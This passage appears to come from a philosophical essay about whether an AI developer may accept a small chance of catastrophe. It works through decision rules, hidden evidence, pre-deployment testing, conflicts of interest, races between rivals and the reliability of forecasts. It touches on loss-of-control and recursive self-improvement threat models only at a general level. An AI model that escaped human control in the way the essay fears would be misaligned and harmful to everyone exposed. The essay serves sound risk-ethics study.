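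A range does not say what to do. At 0.01%, Dana's run has an expected value of about 0.5 units. At 10% it is

(0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 5,000) = −499.1.

Under a cautious rule, she must judge each option by the worst probability in the range, so she should not go ahead. Using the gravest fair description leads to the same conclusion. A permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one probability in the range. Because the run is worthwhile at 0.01%, she may then go ahead or not.

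Elga raised a problem for people who rely on ranges. Suppose your probability for some event is anywhere between 10% and 80%. Someone offers you a bet that loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, then a second bet that wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. The permissive rule lets you refuse each bet, since each looks bad somewhere in the range, even though taking both guarantees a $5 gain. The rule lets people reason from one end of the range for one choice and the other end for the next. This could tempt a developer like Dana to use 10% when asking investors to pay for safety research and 0.01% when deciding whether to train the system. She should at least have to use the same figures for both.

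Sometimes people don't need to agree on a probability because they agree on which side of a threshold it falls. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers in 2026. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would accept to keep America's lead in AI. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* says that over half thought the same about humans losing control. Two respondents could both give that answer even if one estimated the risk at 1% and would accept 0.5%, while the other estimated it at 20% and would accept 10%. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) similarly reports that more than half the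 AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Such agreement is useful for policy, but dissenters can still ask why the majority's limit should bind them.

### Evidence that only the developer has

Everyone discussed so far has had the same research to read, but developers also know things about their systems that outsiders do not. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, the Financial Times reported around the time of Hubinger's post that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British government institute that tests such systems.

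Suppose Dana's engineers have run an experiment but not published it. Their result is eight times as likely if the new system would kill everyone as if it would be harmless. To include this evidence, we multiply the odds of disaster by eight.

| Estimate from published research | Estimate with the unpublished result |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 47% |

The experts still disagree widely, but even the most optimistic reading of the published research now gives a probability four times Dana's threshold. If she still sincerely believes the probability is 0.01%, perhaps because she never opened the engineers' report, she may go ahead under a standard based on her beliefs but not under one based on her company's evidence. That evidence was available to her, unlike the bystander's glimpse of the cylinder.

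A standard based on public evidence would be worse still. It would leave the risk at 0.01% as long as the result stayed secret, so the company could make its conduct look more acceptable by hiding what it had found.

Reassuring results that stay secret are harder to deal with. If the unpublished result had instead been eight times as likely from a harmless system as from a dangerous one, it would have lowered the middle estimate from 1% to about 0.13%. The danger would be smaller relative to the company's evidence, but the people exposed could not check this and would have to take the word of the company endangering them. If Oberdiek is right that we owe others a description of the risk that we can justify to them, Dana can hardly rely on evidence that she refuses to show anybody. This gives her a reason to publish reassuring results, or at least to let independent testers see them, but not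 a reason to ignore alarming results until they are public.

### How much a developer must find out

Dana may not have run the experiment yet. Suppose a test would detect 80% of lethal systems before they could do any damage, and would never raise a false alarm. If she starts from her own estimate of 0.01%, going ahead without the test is worth

0.9999 − (0.0001 × 5,000) ≈ 0.5 units.

With the test, only a fifth of the danger remains, and the plan is worth

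0.9999 − (0.00002 × 5,000) ≈ 0.9 units.

The test is therefore worth about 0.4 units to her. She ought to run it unless the delay would lose her more than 40% of everything she hopes to gain, even though she thinks a disaster is very unlikely. Pierce, the doctor who used kerosene, was in a similar position, since he could have consulted a medical book first.

The calculation comes out differently with the other estimates. Starting from 1%, passing the test would still leave a probability of about 0.2%, ten times the threshold, so Dana should not go ahead whether the system passes or fails. Starting from 10%, the remaining probability would be over 2%. People who accept those estimates would want much better tests and would see this one as a way of making an unacceptable project look careful.

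Oberdiek's advice to start from a rough idea of the danger works for someone about to fire at a tent, but less well when sensible people's rough ideas differ by a factor of a thousand. The danger is also harder to check in advance than it was with the revolver, whose cylinder the shooter could open without firing. Some facts about an AI system can be discovered only after somebody has trained it, and training it may be part of the danger.

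Conscientious investigation may not be enough either. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about what would probably happen if AI systems designed better AI systems, which then designed still better ones. If he is right, Dana might not learn much from more experiments, because nobody would know what the results implied about later generations of systems. Zimmerman would then say that she should do whatever offers the best prospect given her ignorance. A defender of the people exposed to the risk could reply that when a danger can't be assessed, the developer has a reason to wait until it can.

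### Judging one's own risk

Dana also stands to make a great deal of money. If developers in her position would call their systems safe whether or not they were, her saying so should not change anyone's estimate. Even an honest judge must step aside from a case in which they have a financial interest, and one could argue that a company likewise should not set the probability by which others will judge it.

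However, the direction of the bias is not obvious. Axios notes that many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Others thought the post was a terrible public relations mistake. We normally give extra weight to statements against the speaker's interests, but to do that we need to know what those interests are.

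Competition also gives developers a reason to discount their own part in the danger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns of a "real risk" that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control, and says every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Companies whose senior staff signed it will find it difficult to argue that they had no reason to think their work dangerous.

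They can still argue that stopping would achieve nothing. Suppose Dana has one rival, and the probability of disaster is 1% if one or both companies train the system and 0 if neither does. If the rival is going ahead anyway, Dana's run adds nothing to the danger, and the rival can say the same about hers. Neither has increased the probability, but together they have exposed everyone to a 1% risk of death.

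All the estimates in the earlier table have this limitation, because they measure how probable a catastrophe is given what everybody does, not how much any one company adds to it. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. On that view both companies act wrongly. But Parfit's principle doesn't settle how to divide the complaint between them, or what Dana should do if she can't persuade her rival to stop. Conitzer treats the decision to start self-improvement as a game between two parties who face the same choice. In such a game, each party's probabilities have to account for what the other will do, which depends partly on what the other expects them to do.

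### Whether the estimates are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. Forecasters cannot extrapolate from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, because AI has never caused an extinction. They also have no theory of AI comparable to the well-tested physics that astronomers use to calculate the risk of an asteroid strike. That leaves forecasters' judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can measure how good forecasters are at predicting rare or unprecedented events. Shendruk similarly complains that the figures sound scientific although no data support them.

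The point about measuring skill is a strong one. Suppose a forecaster assigns 1% to each of 100 unrelated disasters and none of them happens. If 1% was right every time, the probability of that record was

0.99^100 ≈ 37%,

so the record gives little reason to think the forecaster was wrong. Yet it would also be just what we should expect if the right figure had been 0.01%. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about elections, wars and prices, where probabilities are rarely so small and answers arrive within a year or two. Their success on those questions doesn't show that their 0.38% was better than the experts' 3%.

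But the argument applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Without data, Dana has no better support for 0.01% than Hubinger has for 10%, and a government that ignores all the numbers has not shown that the risk is small. If it leaves developers alone because the probability is unknown, it has still decided to treat the danger as acceptable. Hansson argues that decision-makers would be irrational and morally indefensible if they ignored all early signs of danger that fall short of scientific proof. He would still want scientists to judge those signs, so that people do not act on misread data.

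Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. They say that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A developer whom the state stops because some forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would have a fair complaint. This is close to the test that contractualists apply to risky acts, and the people exposed to the risk can apply it to the developer's beliefs too. Dana's belief that her system is almost certainly safe is also controversial, and reasonable people reject it. If Hubinger's credence does not justify stopping her, it is hard to see why hers justifies exposing eight billion others to the danger.

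Even if one accepts this symmetry, the two sides' losses may be unequal, since a delayed developer can usually start later. If so, measures that keep the option of stopping should be easier to justify than a ban. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for such a measure, government support for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI research. Dana could support that at 0.01%, for the same reason that she ought to run the test. Whether she may train her system before such tools exist still depends on which of the three estimates counts.
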